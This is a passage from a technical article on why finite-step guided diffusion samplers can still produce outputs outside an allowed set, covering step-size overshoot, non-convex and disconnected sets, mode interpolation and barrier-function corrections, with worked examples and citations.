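where $t$ is the noise level. Adding it to the score replaces the posterior mean $m_t(x)$ with $m^S_t(x)$, so the last step outputs $m^S_t(x)$.

If $S$ is convex, this average of points in $S$ also lies in $S$, regardless of the step size or where the earlier steps left the sample. In the half-line example with $\Delta = 0.01$, a path at 0.9 ends at 1.053, and even a path at 0.7 ends at 1.028.

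The step size still affects the quality of the outputs. If one noise-free step covers the whole half-line run, every output is 1.53, the mean of all allowed outputs. This satisfies the constraint but removes all variety. An image sampler would similarly return a blurred average.

Leaving out the noise is not enough if the sampler holds the wrong quantity fixed during the step. DDIM holds the predicted clean output fixed and reaches it when the noise level falls to zero. The deterministic update formula given at the start holds the score and the steering term fixed instead. If it covers all the remaining time $t$ in one step, with $\gamma = 1$, it gives

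$$\frac{e^t}{e^t+1}\,\big(x + m^S_t(x)\big),$$

which for small $t$ is about halfway between the current state and the average. A sample 0.1 outside $S$ whose average is 0.05 inside would end 0.025 outside.

In practice, the first assumption to fail is that $h$ is exact. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes every practical conditioning method as a way of approximating $h$. With an approximate $h$, the output is no longer an average over $S$. Suppose the half-line sampler is exact until its last step, which has size 0.01 and adds no noise, and the push in that step is too weak. About 0.02% of outputs end outside $S$ if the push is 10% too weak, and about 3% do if it is 50% too weak. Neither error causes violations in continuous time, because even a weakened push keeps growing, but a single long step uses the push only once.

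A guidance strength above 1 also breaks the argument. The last step then outputs

$$m_t(x) + \gamma\,\big(m^S_t(x) - m_t(x)\big),$$

which lies beyond $m^S_t(x)$ on the line from the ordinary prediction. Let $S$ be the interval from 1 to 1.1, with the sample at 0.9 and a last step of 0.01. At $\gamma = 1$ the output is 1.038, inside the interval. At $\gamma = 2$ it is 1.177, already past the far end.

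Samplers that stop early, with a little noise remaining, output the average only if they add a final denoising step. Few interesting sets of images are convex, so the average can also lie outside $S$.

### How steps overshoot

The interval example illustrates a general problem with explicit steps, which calculate the push at the start of the step and hold it fixed. Suppose the push towards a point is $k$ times the distance from it. In continuous time the distance shrinks smoothly, but an explicit step of length $\Delta$ multiplies it by $1 - k\Delta$. If $k\Delta$ is between 1 and 2, the sample overshoots the point but ends up closer to it, and if $k\Delta$ exceeds 2, the sample ends up farther away than it started and each further step increases the distance. With $k = 100$, a step of 0.005 halves the distance, whereas a step of 0.03 doubles it and puts the sample on the opposite side.

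Numerical analysts call an equation stiff when a strong restoring term like this forces a method to take much shorter steps than the smoothness of the solution would suggest. Guidance makes the equation stiffer in two ways. First, the strength $\gamma$ multiplies $k$, so doubling $\gamma$ halves the longest stable step. Second, a steering term that confines outputs gets steeper towards the end. In the half-line example, the push on a path well outside $S$ is roughly the path's distance from 1 divided by the remaining time, so $k$ grows from about 100 to about 10,000 as the remaining time falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

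Wu and colleagues show how step size affects guidance towards the middle of the three Gaussian classes in a row. In continuous time, the samples contract towards the middle. With finite steps and strong guidance, samples near the middle jump across it and land farther out, while samples very far out still move inwards. The samples thus form two clusters, one on each side, close to the classes that guidance was meant to avoid.

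Their proposition covers the later part of the deterministic run. It guarantees contraction for $\gamma - 1$ up to a threshold, which is at most $1/(|\mu|^2\Delta)$, where $|\mu|$ is the distance between neighbouring classes and $\Delta$ is the longest step. With the values in their experiment, this limit is 1.25 for steps of 0.1 and 3.1 for steps of 0.04. In their plots, the cluster splits at a much lower guidance strength when the steps are longer, and they observed the same effect with the stochastic sampler.

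### Shorter steps near the end

The usual response is to shorten the steps in proportion to the remaining time. The identity for the steering term shows why this helps. If any two data points are at most $R$ apart, then so are $m^S_t(x)$ and $m_t(x)$. The steering term is therefore at most $e^{-t}R/\sigma_t^2$ (Jaiswal and Farooque give the same bound), which never exceeds $R/(2t)$. In the stochastic sampler, steering then moves the sample by at most $\gamma\kappa R$ in a step that covers a fraction $\kappa$ of the remaining time, however close the end is. With equal steps, $\kappa$ rises to 1 in the last step, and the limit rises to $\gamma R$.

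Steps that shrink over time also make a very short last step practical. In the half-line example, a violation rate of one in 10,000 would take more than 16 million equal steps of $6\times10^{-8}$. If each step instead reduces the remaining time by a factor of 1.1, about 175 steps are enough to end with a step of the same length. This comparison leaves out the errors from the longer steps before the last one. The threshold $\kappa_0$ in Cao and colleagues' theorem is a condition on the size of each step relative to the remaining time.

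Exponential integrators solve the linear part of the sampler's equation exactly and approximate only the part that contains the network. This removes the error from the linear part, but the steering term is in the other part and remains stiff. Higher-order solvers also use several evaluations of the network to estimate how its output changes during a step. According to the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), they speed up unguided sampling but can become unstable under strong guidance, and then need more steps than DDIM. A large $\gamma$ amplifies the network's output and its derivatives, and higher-order solvers rely on the derivatives. This problem motivated DPM-Solver++, a solver designed for guided sampling.

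*Error as Signal* (2026) estimates the stiffness at each step and applies a stabilising correction when the estimate exceeds a threshold. The correction grows with the stiffness. The paper's experiments measure image quality with 16 and 32 steps, but they don't measure how often outputs leave a restricted set.

An implicit step does better near a boundary, because it evaluates the push at the end of the step. For the linear push above, it divides the distance by $1 + k\Delta$, which can never cause an overshoot. Çetin and Hok (2021), in *Speeding up the Euler scheme for killed diffusions*, apply the idea to one-dimensional processes that an h-transform keeps inside an interval at all times. In the simplest case, a Brownian motion has to stay positive, $h(x) = x$ and the push is $1/x$. An explicit step of 0.01 from 0.1 has a mean of 0.2 and a noise of 0.1, so it ends below zero in 2.3% of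 cases. The implicit step solves

$$x' - \frac{\Delta}{x'} = x + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x' = \tfrac12\Big(w + \sqrt{w^2 + 4\Delta}\Big) \quad\text{with } w = x + \text{noise}.$$

This is positive whatever the noise. Çetin and Hok prove that the scheme stays inside the interval for a family of concave functions $h$ that are zero at the boundary. For estimating an average, such as the price of an option that becomes worthless at a barrier, the scheme reduces the error after $N$ steps from order $1/\sqrt N$ to order $1/N$.

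This method keeps samples exactly within the set using finite steps, even when the last step adds noise, but it would be hard to use in an image generator. The sampler would have to solve an equation containing a neural network at every step, and the theory so far covers only one dimension. The push also has to be infinite at the boundary throughout the run. If only the final output has to lie in $S$, $h$ is about one half at the boundary until the very end, so the push there is finite until then.

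### Rescaling the steering term

Some methods limit their step size by rescaling the steering term to a fixed length. Jaiswal and Farooque tested how this affects violations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using two constraints that a program can check: enough red pixels and a bright upper half. With ordinary classifier guidance at $\gamma = 2$, 99.0% and 99.7% of images satisfied them, respectively. When the researchers gave every sample the same step length at each noise level, keeping the direction and the average length unchanged, the rates fell to 80.6% and 82.5%, while image quality stayed almost the same. The rates fell by similar amounts with two other classifiers.

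The rates fell because fixed-length steps remove the effect of dividing by $h$ in $\nabla h/h$, which gives the largest push to the samples most likely to miss $S$. Fixed-length steps push those samples less and push samples that are already safe more. Making the steps proportional to $1/h$ brought the rates back up to 89.0% and 94.3%. Fixed-length steps can still reach high rates if they are strong enough. At $\gamma = 5$ every image passed, but the images were much less varied and realistic.

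The same paper also compared sampling with 1,000 steps and with 100 longer ones. With a learned $h$ and $\gamma = 2$, 97.2% of images met the red-pixel constraint with 1,000 steps and 99.5% with 100. For the other constraint, the rate was 99.5% in both cases. So longer steps did not increase violations, although the half-line calculation might suggest they would. But changing the number of steps also changed the unguided images, of which 31.5% met the red-pixel constraint with 1,000 steps and 46.0% with 100. In a sampler with a learned steering term, such effects can easily outweigh the $\sqrt\Delta$ term.

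### What recent error bounds imply for violations

Much recent theory concerns how closely a finite-step sampler follows its continuous-time ideal. *Forward-Value Discretization* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts the sampler and the ideal process from the same state, drives them with the same noise, and measures the average distance between their endpoints. For two standard stochastic samplers, this distance falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of steps. The second sampler uses a higher-order approximation, but this does not improve the rate, even with exact scores. A comparable deterministic solver reaches a rate of $1/N^2$.

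This is a bound on distance, but it limits violations if few ideal outputs lie near the boundary. Suppose that all ideal outputs lie in $S$, that the share within $r$ of the boundary is at most $br$, and that the average distance is at most $c/N$. An actual output can be outside only if the ideal one was within $r$ of the boundary or the two are more than $r$ apart. By Markov's inequality, the violation probability is then at most

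$$br + \frac{c}{Nr}, \qquad \text{which is } 2\sqrt{bc/N} \text{ for the best choice of } r.$$

A first-order bound on distance thus gives a cap that falls only as $1/\sqrt N$, the same rate as in the half-line example. However, the theorem does not cover a sharp boundary down to zero noise, because it assumes that the predicted clean output has bounded second derivatives, and near the edge of $S$ these grow without limit as the noise disappears. It also applies only down to a fixed positive noise level and does not cover guided sampling, which is left as an open question.

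The paper's own samplers approximate an implicit step. Such a step evaluates the network at its endpoint, which requires solving an equation, so the samplers use an estimate of the endpoint instead. This considerably improves images made with few steps, but using an estimate loses the property that kept Çetin and Hok's scheme inside its interval.

*Geometry-Aware Discretization Error of Diffusion Models* (Hurault, Moreau and Peyré, 2026) calculates the leading error exactly instead of bounding it. For a smooth function of the output, the leading error in its average is proportional to the step size. In the deterministic sampler, each step contributes according to how much the path accelerates during it, so a straight path at constant speed has no error. The theory does not cover the violation rate, which is the average of a function that equals 1 outside $S$ and 0 inside. That function jumps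 at the boundary, and the drift of an exactly steered sampler is not smooth there either.

The analysis does cover one kind of thin set, a flat subspace containing Gaussian data. If the noise level follows a power $\beta$ of the time remaining, the mean squared distance of the outputs from the subspace falls as $N^{-2\beta}$. A steep schedule can therefore bring outputs extremely close to the subspace, but they can still lie outside it. Hurault and colleagues also predict that samplers with few steps should add less noise during sampling, and tests on face images support this. Less noise would also narrow the risky layer in the half-line example, but these tests measured image quality, not violations.

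A bound in total variation distance applies to violations directly. For guided samplers, Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, prove that the squared distance between the finite-step and continuous-time outputs is at most

$$C\left(\frac{(1+w^2)\,L^2 D \log^3 N}{N} + \frac{(1+w^4)\,L^2 R^2\log^4 N}{N^2} + (1+w^2)\,\varepsilon^2\log N\right),$$

where $w = \gamma - 1$, $D$ is the number of dimensions, and $L$ limits how fast the scores change from one state to another. Here $R^2$ bounds the average squared size of the states, the scores and the scores' rates of change, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the average squared score error along guided runs. The violation probability of the actual sampler is at most that of the continuous-time process at the same stopping point, plus this distance. For a large number of steps and exact scores, the distance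 falls roughly as $1/\sqrt N$ and grows in proportion to the guidance strength.

The theorem is hard to apply because $L$ can be very large. In the half-line example, the push at the boundary changes at a rate of 0.64 divided by the remaining time, which is 64 when 0.01 remains. With $L = 64$ in one dimension, and ignoring $C$ and the logarithms, a distance of 1% would take about 40 million steps. As the remaining time approaches zero, $L$ exceeds any fixed limit, so the theorem's assumption fails for a sharply bounded set. The experiment that accompanies the theorem assumes distances of 0.1 and 0.3 rather than measuring them, and calculates how much they could affect the average reciprocal of the classifier's probability for the intended class.

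*Risk-Calibrated Proposal Transport for Finite-Particle Diffusion Steering* (2026) bounds the total variation error from keeping its steering coefficients fixed between time points. The finite-step sampler's own error is a separate term, and the paper gives no general rate for it. A cap on violations for that sampler would also need a bound on this term.

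## What changes when the allowed set is not convex?

Forbidding something usually leaves a set that is not convex. If a robot may pass a pillar on the left or on the right, both paths are allowed, but their average runs through the pillar. With an exact steering term and $\gamma = 1$, a noise-free last step outputs an average of allowed outputs, which a non-convex set may not contain. If $S$ also consists of separate parts, a sampler with finitely many steps and continuous networks cannot reach two of them without sometimes landing between them.

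### An excluded interval on the line

Let the excluded region be the interval $(-1, 1)$, so that $S$ consists of two half-lines. Suppose that, without steering, the remaining noise would carry a path from its current position $y$ to a Gaussian endpoint with mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of an allowed ending is then

$$h(y) = \Phi\Big(\frac{y-1}{\sigma}\Big) + \Phi\Big(\frac{-y-1}{\sigma}\Big),$$

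and the average of the allowed endpoints is

$$m^S(y) = y + \frac{\sigma}{h(y)}\left[\varphi\Big(\frac{1-y}{\sigma}\Big) - \varphi\Big(\frac{1+y}{\sigma}\Big)\right].$$

An exactly steered sampler whose last step adds no noise outputs $m^S(y)$. With $\sigma = 1$, this is 0 at $y = 0$ and about 0.92 at $y = 0.4$, which are both forbidden, and about 1.09 at $y = 0.5$, which is allowed. Any path within 0.45 of the centre at the last step therefore ends at a forbidden value. Doubling the guidance strength narrows this band to 0.26 on each side, but no strength removes it, because the guidance toward the two half-lines cancels at the centre.

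The band causes more violations when more paths are in it at the start of the last step. From $y = 0$, the chance of an allowed ending is 0.32 at $\sigma = 1$ but about 0.00006 at $\sigma = 0.25$. Exact steering multiplies the density of paths by this chance, $h$, and rescales it, so hardly any paths are still in the middle late in the run. The table compares violations with and without steering. It assumes that unsteered outputs are evenly distributed around the interval, that only a small share of them fall inside it, and that the steering is exact up to and including a noise-free last step.

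| Noise $\sigma$ before the last step | Band that ends in the excluded region | Violations as a share of those without steering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | within 0.66 of the centre | 41% |
| 1 | within 0.45 | 15% |
| 0.5 | within 0.24 | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | within 0.10 | 0.001% |

Once the noise is smaller than the excluded interval, violations disappear very quickly, much faster than in the half-line example with fresh noise in the last step. The effect depends on the ratio of the noise to the size of the interval, so if the interval is 100 times narrower, the last step has to start with 100 times less noise. Regions that are small relative to the remaining noise are hard to exclude. When the noise is much larger than the interval, removing the few forbidden endpoints hardly changes the average, and the sampler enters the interval about as often as it would without steering.

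A region is effectively smaller in high dimensions, because Gaussian noise moves a point by about $\sigma\sqrt{D}$ in $D$ dimensions. If the excluded region is a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, nearly all unsteered paths leave it, even from its centre, until $\sigma$ has fallen to about 0.01. Until then, $h$ stays close to 1 and the push stays close to zero. Real images probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, which weakens the effect. Still, a sampler that has to avoid images very close to one particular picture gets its steering signal very late in the run.

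### Why a continuous sampler cannot jump a gap

The excluded interval cuts $S$ in two, which causes a problem that even very short steps cannot entirely remove. A sampler with $N$ steps turns a starting noise vector and up to $N$ fresh ones into an output. In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) write this as a single function of all the noise vectors by composing the steps. The function is continuous if the learned score and the steering term are continuous.

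The space of noise vectors is connected, meaning that a path within it joins any two points. A continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set, so if the sampler is continuous, its possible outputs also form a connected set. If $S$ consists of two disjoint closed parts and the sampler can reach both, these outputs can't all lie in $S$, and some noise vector must produce an output outside it. Because $S$ is closed, all sufficiently similar noise vectors also produce outputs outside $S$. Together these vectors have positive probability, so the violation probability is greater than zero.

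The argument holds at every guidance strength and also for an exact steering term, which is continuous at every time before the end. This does not contradict the h-transform theorem, because in that theorem the push grows without bound and the process is not limited to a finite number of steps.

Fall, Diop and Daoudi (2026), in *Morphological Flow Matching*, state the same obstruction for single-step generators. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) gives the version for deterministic samplers. These samplers use a smooth, invertible continuous-time flow, which preserves the number of connected parts, so thin bridges of probability remain between the parts. Thinner bridges require a drift that changes very abruptly from one state to the next, which makes the equation stiff.

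How much probability has to fall in the gap depends on the sampler's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two noise vectors. Let $A$ be one part of $S$, let the sampler reach it with probability $\lambda$, and let the gap have width $w$. Any noise vector within $w/L$ of one that produces an output in $A$ must itself produce an output within $w$ of $A$, which means in $A$ or in the gap. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how little probability such an enlargement can add. If a set of noise vectors has probability $\lambda$, then the set of all points within $\varepsilon$ of it has probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\lambda) + \varepsilon)$. Hence

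$$P(\text{output in the gap}) \;\ge\; \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\lambda) + \frac{w}{L}\Big) - \lambda.$$

This follows from the main theorem of Salmona and colleagues and does not depend on the number of dimensions. If the gap has width 1 and half the outputs fall on one side of it, at least 4.0% of outputs fall in the gap when $L = 10$, and at least 0.4% when $L = 100$. A violation rate of one in 10,000 requires an $L$ of about 4,000. If one side receives 90% of the outputs, the minimum at $L = 10$ falls to about 1.6%.

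They also prove a lower bound on the total variation distance between the outputs and the data when the data lie on two separate parts of $S$. This bound is less informative about violations, because a sampler that reaches only one part is far from the data but may never leave $S$.

### How steep can a diffusion sampler be?

These percentages are a serious limit for generators that apply one network once, such as generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs). A diffusion sampler applies its network many times, and each application can stretch distances further. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) proves the standard estimate that following a deterministic flow for a time $T$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $e^{\ell T}$, where $\ell$ is the Lipschitz constant of the drift. With a modest $\ell = 2$ and $T = 5$, the factor can reach about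 22,000. The isoperimetric bound would then require only that at least 0.002% of outputs fall in a gap of width 1. So for a diffusion sampler, the connectedness argument rules out a violation probability of zero but allows a very small one.

Experiments by Salmona and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on 50,000 samples from two Gaussians with means $m$ and $-m$ and variance 1. By their theorem, a single map that reproduced these data exactly would need a Lipschitz constant of at least $e^{m^2/2}$, which is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ at $m = 10$. The VAE put many samples between the two peaks. The GAN put few there but missed parts of the data. Both put about the minimum probability between the peaks that their Lipschitz constants allowed. The diffusion model put less there than the GAN, although its network had a much smaller Lipschitz constant.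 Salmona and colleagues think this is probably because the whole sampler has a far larger Lipschitz constant than the network inside it.

### Samples that fall between modes

Diffusion models produce outputs in the gaps, and learned scores seem to be the main reason. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a model on three narrow Gaussians with means 1, 2 and 3 and standard deviation 0.05. Some of the model's 100 million samples lay between neighbouring peaks, where the data have practically no probability. Such samples became rarer with more training data, more sampling steps, and when the third peak moved from 3 to 4. In a two-dimensional grid of 25 Gaussians, they appeared only between nearest neighbours.

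When Aithal and colleagues replaced the learned score with the exact one, they saw no such samples. The exact score is hard to learn halfway between two of these peaks, where it changes from about $-190$ to 190 within a distance of 0.02. The trained network's score changed much more gradually there. Its predicted clean output therefore moved smoothly from one peak to the other instead of jumping, and some sampling paths ended between them.

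The image experiment used small training pictures, each with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. Around 5% of the generated pictures contained the same shape twice. In these runs the predicted clean image kept changing for longer, so its variance over a stretch of the run could be used to detect faults. A filter based on this variance removed 95% of the faulty pictures and kept 95% of the good ones, which would reduce the share of faulty pictures from 5% to about 0.3%. On photographs of hands, where the faults were missing or extra fingers, the filter removed only 80% of the faulty images and also lost 19% of the good ones.

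Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tried to correct the cause by adding a term to the training loss that penalises a score for changing too slowly from place to place. On three Gaussians in a row, this reduced the share of samples outside the data's effective support from 0.0052% to 0.0027%. On a grid of 25 Gaussians, it made little difference (1.18% against 1.08%). Faulty pictures of four playing cards fell much more, from 22.4% to 2.3%; a program can check these pictures by testing whether the symbols match the value. For chessboards, illegal positions fell from 71% to 56% with a pixel-based model and from 11.7% to 9.3% with a latent diffusion model.

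The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. For a point at distance $r$ from the data, Bhosale and colleagues prove that the model's density is at least

$$C\,\exp\!\Big(-Br - \frac{\ell}{2}\,r^2\Big),$$

where $C$ is the lowest density on the edge of the data region, $B$ the largest size of the learned score and $\ell$ its Lipschitz constant. This is a floor. A steeper score lowers the floor, but the density need not follow it down. The floor is also positive for every finite $B$ and $\ell$, so training of this kind can make violations rarer but cannot eliminate them. In a further test on playing cards, the researchers repeatedly added the model's own valid pictures to the training set and retrained it. The rate of faulty pictures fell from 8.0% to 1.2% over five rounds and then only to 1.1% in the sixth.

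It is also unclear how many of these faults come from gaps between allowed outputs. A card with five symbols and the number six is not obviously an average of two valid cards. In their shapes experiment, Aithal and colleagues found that the faulty pictures lay between valid ones in the network's internal representation, not in pixel space. The connectedness argument still applies to the pixels, but it shows only that some outputs must be faulty, not what they look like.

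### Samplers that escape the argument

The argument assumes continuity, so it does not apply to a sampler that jumps. In the interval example, a final rule could send every forbidden output to 1 if it is positive and to $-1$ otherwise. Fall and colleagues build a jump into the generator. Their network has kinks, and the generator moves each noise vector along the network's gradient, which changes abruptly at a kink. On eight separate Gaussians, their generator separated the peaks in a single step, while three competing methods with continuous one-step maps left bridges of points between them. The paper does not count stray points, but it reports a statistical distance to the data of 0.070, compared with 0.067 between two samples of the data.

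Adding fresh noise does not help, because the output is still a continuous function of all the noise vectors together. Noise does help in a related robotics problem. In a bounded space with obstacles, no smooth rule that depends only on the robot's position can bring it to its target from every starting point. Elamvazhuthi (2026) proves in *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* that the robot arrives with probability one if the rule pulls it towards the target and adds noise that fades as it gets close. But the free space has to be connected, and the robot stays out of the obstacles because the process reflects off them. The theorem also allows unlimited time, and a non-convex obstacle can trap the robot for very long, whereas a diffusion sampler has a fixed number of steps. On the other hand, a sampler's noisy intermediate states may pass through an obstacle,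 since only the final output has to be allowed.

A sampler can also stay out of the gap by producing nothing from one of the parts. This satisfies the constraint but reduces variety, as often happens with GANs. An ImageNet comparison by Bhosale and colleagues suggests the same trade-off for a steering method called Dynamic Guidance. About 75% of its images were close enough to real ones to count as realistic, but they covered only 23% of the variety in the data. Bhosale and colleagues' own method scored 68% and 51%. Rejection, which discards forbidden outputs and tries again, also avoids the gap, because the decision to discard is discontinuous.

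Finally, an allowed set can be connected without being convex. Removing a disc from the plane, or a ball from a higher-dimensional space, leaves a connected set, and a continuous sampler can cover all of it without violations. For example, a sampler can draw two Gaussian numbers $z_1$ and $z_2$ and output the point at distance $1 + |z_1|$ from the origin and angle $z_2$. This point is never inside the disc of radius 1 centered at the origin, but it can be anywhere else in the plane. Many practical exclusions also leave the allowed set connected, so the need for connectedness does not by itself make them impossible to enforce.

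A continuous correction still cannot move every point out of the ball while leaving all allowed points where they are. Such a correction would give a continuous map from the solid ball onto its surface that keeps the surface fixed, which Brouwer's no-retraction theorem forbids. A correction to an existing sampler must therefore either change some outputs that were already allowed or jump in direction at some point.

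### Steering directions that cancel or vanish

For a single ball, the jump is usually at the centre. Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Shielded Diffusion*, exclude balls around protected images. If the predicted clean output $\hat{x}$ lies in a ball with centre $z$ and radius $r$, their method moves it straight out to the surface by adding

$$\frac{r\,(\hat{x} - z)}{|\hat{x} - z|} - (\hat{x} - z).$$

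The move has no direction at $\hat{x} = z$, but a prediction almost never lands exactly there. If the balls are disjoint, the move always takes the prediction out of the excluded region. If they overlap, the method adds up the moves for all balls that contain the prediction, and the sum can leave the prediction inside the excluded region.

A one-dimensional example shows how corrections can partly cancel. Take two balls of radius 1, centred at 0.5 and $-0.5$, which together exclude everything from $-1.5$ to 1.5. A prediction at 0.1 lies in both. Leaving the first requires a move of $-0.6$, and leaving the second requires a move of 0.4. Their sum, $-0.2$, moves the prediction to $-0.1$, still inside both balls, and repeating the correction returns it to 0.1. Kirchhof and colleagues found that multiplying the correction by about 1.6 works well across several models. Here, that would move the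 prediction to $-0.22$, then to 0.48, and gradually out of the overlap, unless it started exactly at 0. They also report that typically only one ball is active at a time, in which case there is no second correction to cancel the first.

Penalties for several obstacles have the same weakness. *Logic-Guided Vector Fields for Constrained Generative Modeling* (2026) notes that even if each obstacle's penalty has a useful slope, the slopes can cancel at points between the obstacles. A sample that stops there may be in free space, which is harmless, or within the safety margins of both obstacles. Naderiparizi and colleagues prove that their growing pushes for several constraints can be added together, because the summed distance function is zero only where every constraint holds. Their proof does not ensure that the function has a slope everywhere else.

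A slope can also vanish with only one obstacle, as it nearly does in the middle of the obstacles in BridgeGuard. A similar problem occurs in the traffic model of Naderiparizi and colleagues, which measures a collision by the area in which two vehicles overlap. If a small vehicle lies wholly inside a large one, shifting it slightly doesn't change that area, so the gradient gives no direction in which to move it. In their tests, the bigger problem came early in the run, when noise produced enormous vehicles far off the road and the resulting gradients overwhelmed the learned score. They solved this by scaling the noisy scene back to a normal size before computing the distance.

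If the steering term is exact, a stationary point inside an excluded region is usually unstable. In the interval example, noise moves a sample off the centre, and even a small displacement makes the steering term push it further away. A sample is more likely to get stuck if it arrives late, when little noise is left, or if an approximate steering term is nearly zero over a wide area instead of at a single point.

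### When non-convexity does little harm

In practice, samplers often work well on sets that are far from convex. Naderiparizi and colleagues tested a checkerboard whose allowed squares meet only at their corners. A standard diffusion model trained on 1,000 points from these squares produced quite a few forbidden samples. Models with a growing push produced none or almost none with 100 sampling steps. The push also removed nearly all violations in their traffic test, where the allowed set is not convex either. Cao and colleagues saw no sign of a problem in their plots of non-convex targets. Some barrier methods, which correct every step, do not assume convexity.

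One reason, suggested by the interval example, is that the squares and the vehicles are large compared with the noise that remains before the last step, so a well-steered sample is on one side of them long before the end. Another may be that the training data in both of Naderiparizi and colleagues' tests lay entirely in $S$, so the score already pointed away from the forbidden areas and the push only had to correct the score's errors.

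*Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (2025) describes a harder case. Its model learned to generate trajectories in a space without obstacles, and the obstacles appeared only when sampling began. Guidance with a penalty made collisions less common, but some trajectories still went through an obstacle. Projecting each state onto the allowed set avoided the obstacles but distorted the trajectories, which then broke the laws of motion. The two papers used different tasks and methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data. But a user who adds a new exclusion to a finished image generator also faces this harder case, because the model has already learned to produce the images that guidance must now prevent.

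## Can a correction computed at every step guarantee the final output?

A sampler can keep every output in the allowed set $S$, even with long steps and a poor score estimate, if it draws each step's noise first and then computes a correction that accounts for it. An ordinary steering term depends only on the current state, so the noise added afterwards can undo its effect. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) uses this idea to prove a guarantee for samplers with finite steps, provided that every step satisfies an exact condition. The paper's algorithm enforces only an approximation of that condition, and no theorem shows that the guarantee still holds under the approximation.

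### A tube that narrows to the allowed set

The method describes $S$ by a barrier function $b$, a smooth function that is non-negative exactly on $S$. For example, $b(x) = x - 1$ works for the half-line above 1, and $b(x) = R^2 - |x-z|^2$ works for a disc with centre $z$ and radius $R$.

The starting noise almost always lies outside $S$, so requiring $b \ge 0$ from the beginning would take a violent first correction. Gadginmath and colleagues therefore add a slack $r_k$ that shrinks from step to step, and work with the margin

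$$M_k = b(x_k) + r_k.$$

The states with a non-negative margin form a tube around $S$. The initial slack $r_0$ is large enough for the tube to contain the starting noise. The slack never grows, and it is zero after the last step $N$, so the tube ends as $S$ itself. If a half-line run starts at 0 and the slack shrinks linearly from 1, the tube is everything from 0 up at the start, from 0.5 up halfway through and from 1 up at the end.

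With a correction $u_k$, a step of length $\Delta$ is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + (f_k + u_k)\,\Delta + g_k\sqrt{\Delta}\;\xi_k,$$

where $f_k$ is the drift with the learned score, $g_k$ the size of the noise and $\xi_k$ the Gaussian noise itself. The correction has to ensure that

$$M_{k+1} \ge (1-\alpha\Delta)\,M_k,$$

where the positive number $\alpha$ limits how fast the sample may approach the edge of the tube.

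By Theorem 4.2, the output lies in $S$ if this condition holds at every step and $\alpha\Delta \le 1$. The proof is by induction. The first margin $M_0$ is non-negative by the choice of $r_0$. If $M_k$ is non-negative, so is $(1-\alpha\Delta)M_k$, and therefore so is $M_{k+1}$. The slack is zero after the last step, so $b(x_N) = M_N \ge 0$ and $x_N$ lies in $S$.

The argument holds for every sequence of noise values and does not require a convex set, an accurate score or short steps, but it assumes that a suitable correction exists and that the sampler finds it. Only the last step determines whether the output lies in $S$. The earlier corrections keep the last one small, which matters for output quality.

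### Why the correction must see the noise

If $u_k$ depends only on the current state, fresh Gaussian noise can still carry the sample out of $S$, however strong the correction. Unlike a controller for a real robot, which must act before the next gust of wind can be measured, a program that simulates the process can draw $\xi_k$ first and then choose $u_k$ to compensate for it.

In the half-line example, a last step of 0.01 with fresh noise left about 4% of outputs outside $S$, even with the exact steering term. A correction that takes that noise into account leaves none outside. For example, it moves a proposed output of 0.95 up to at least 1. This is close to projection, which the next section covers, except that the tube spreads the correction over the whole run.

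Extreme noise may require a very large correction. Gadginmath and colleagues acknowledge this but report that it caused no difficulty in their experiments.

### How far the corrections shift the outputs

The algorithm chooses the smallest correction that satisfies its condition at each step. To justify this choice, Gadginmath and colleagues state a bound on the KL divergence between the corrected and uncorrected outputs:

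$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{corrected} \,\|\, \text{uncorrected}) \;\le\; \frac12\,\mathbb{E}\sum_k \frac{|u_k|^2}{g_k^2}\,\Delta.$$

Because of the factor $1/g_k^2$, a correction of a given size counts a quarter as much when the noise is twice as large. Corrections should therefore count less early on, when the noise is large and only the image's coarse structure is settled.

The bound is correct for a correction that depends only on the state. It is the finite-step version of the quantity $K$ that Girsanov's theorem gives for an error in the steering term. The bound can fail if the correction depends on the noise. In a half-line run that starts at 0 and takes a single step of length 1 with no drift and $g = 1$, the smallest correction moves every proposed output below 1 to exactly 1, so 84% of the outputs equal 1. The uncorrected sampler produces exactly 1 with probability zero, so the divergence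 is infinite, but the right-hand side is 0.96. The proof fails because it fixes the noise and then still treats the step as Gaussian. Correcting early may still be a sound idea, but this theorem does not establish that. The guarantee about $S$ is unaffected.

### From the exact condition to the algorithm

The exact condition involves $b(x_{k+1})$, which depends on the unknown correction in a possibly complicated way. The algorithm replaces $b$ with its linear approximation at the current state:

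$$M_k + \nabla b(x_k)\cdot(x_{k+1}-x_k) + (r_{k+1}-r_k) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha\Delta)\,M_k.$$

(It also treats the slack as linear within each step.) This is a single linear inequality in $u_k$, so the smallest correction that satisfies it has a simple formula. If the proposed step already satisfies the inequality, the correction is zero. Otherwise, the correction moves the sample along $\nabla b$ just far enough to satisfy it.

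The linear approximation ignores the curvature of $b$, which contributes an error roughly proportional to the squared length of the step. A deterministic step has a length of order $\Delta$, so the error is of order $\Delta^2$. Noise makes a stochastic step much longer, of order $\sqrt\Delta$, so the error is of order $\Delta$. Gadginmath and colleagues expect the safety margins to absorb this error in practice, but they prove no bound on the accumulated violation.

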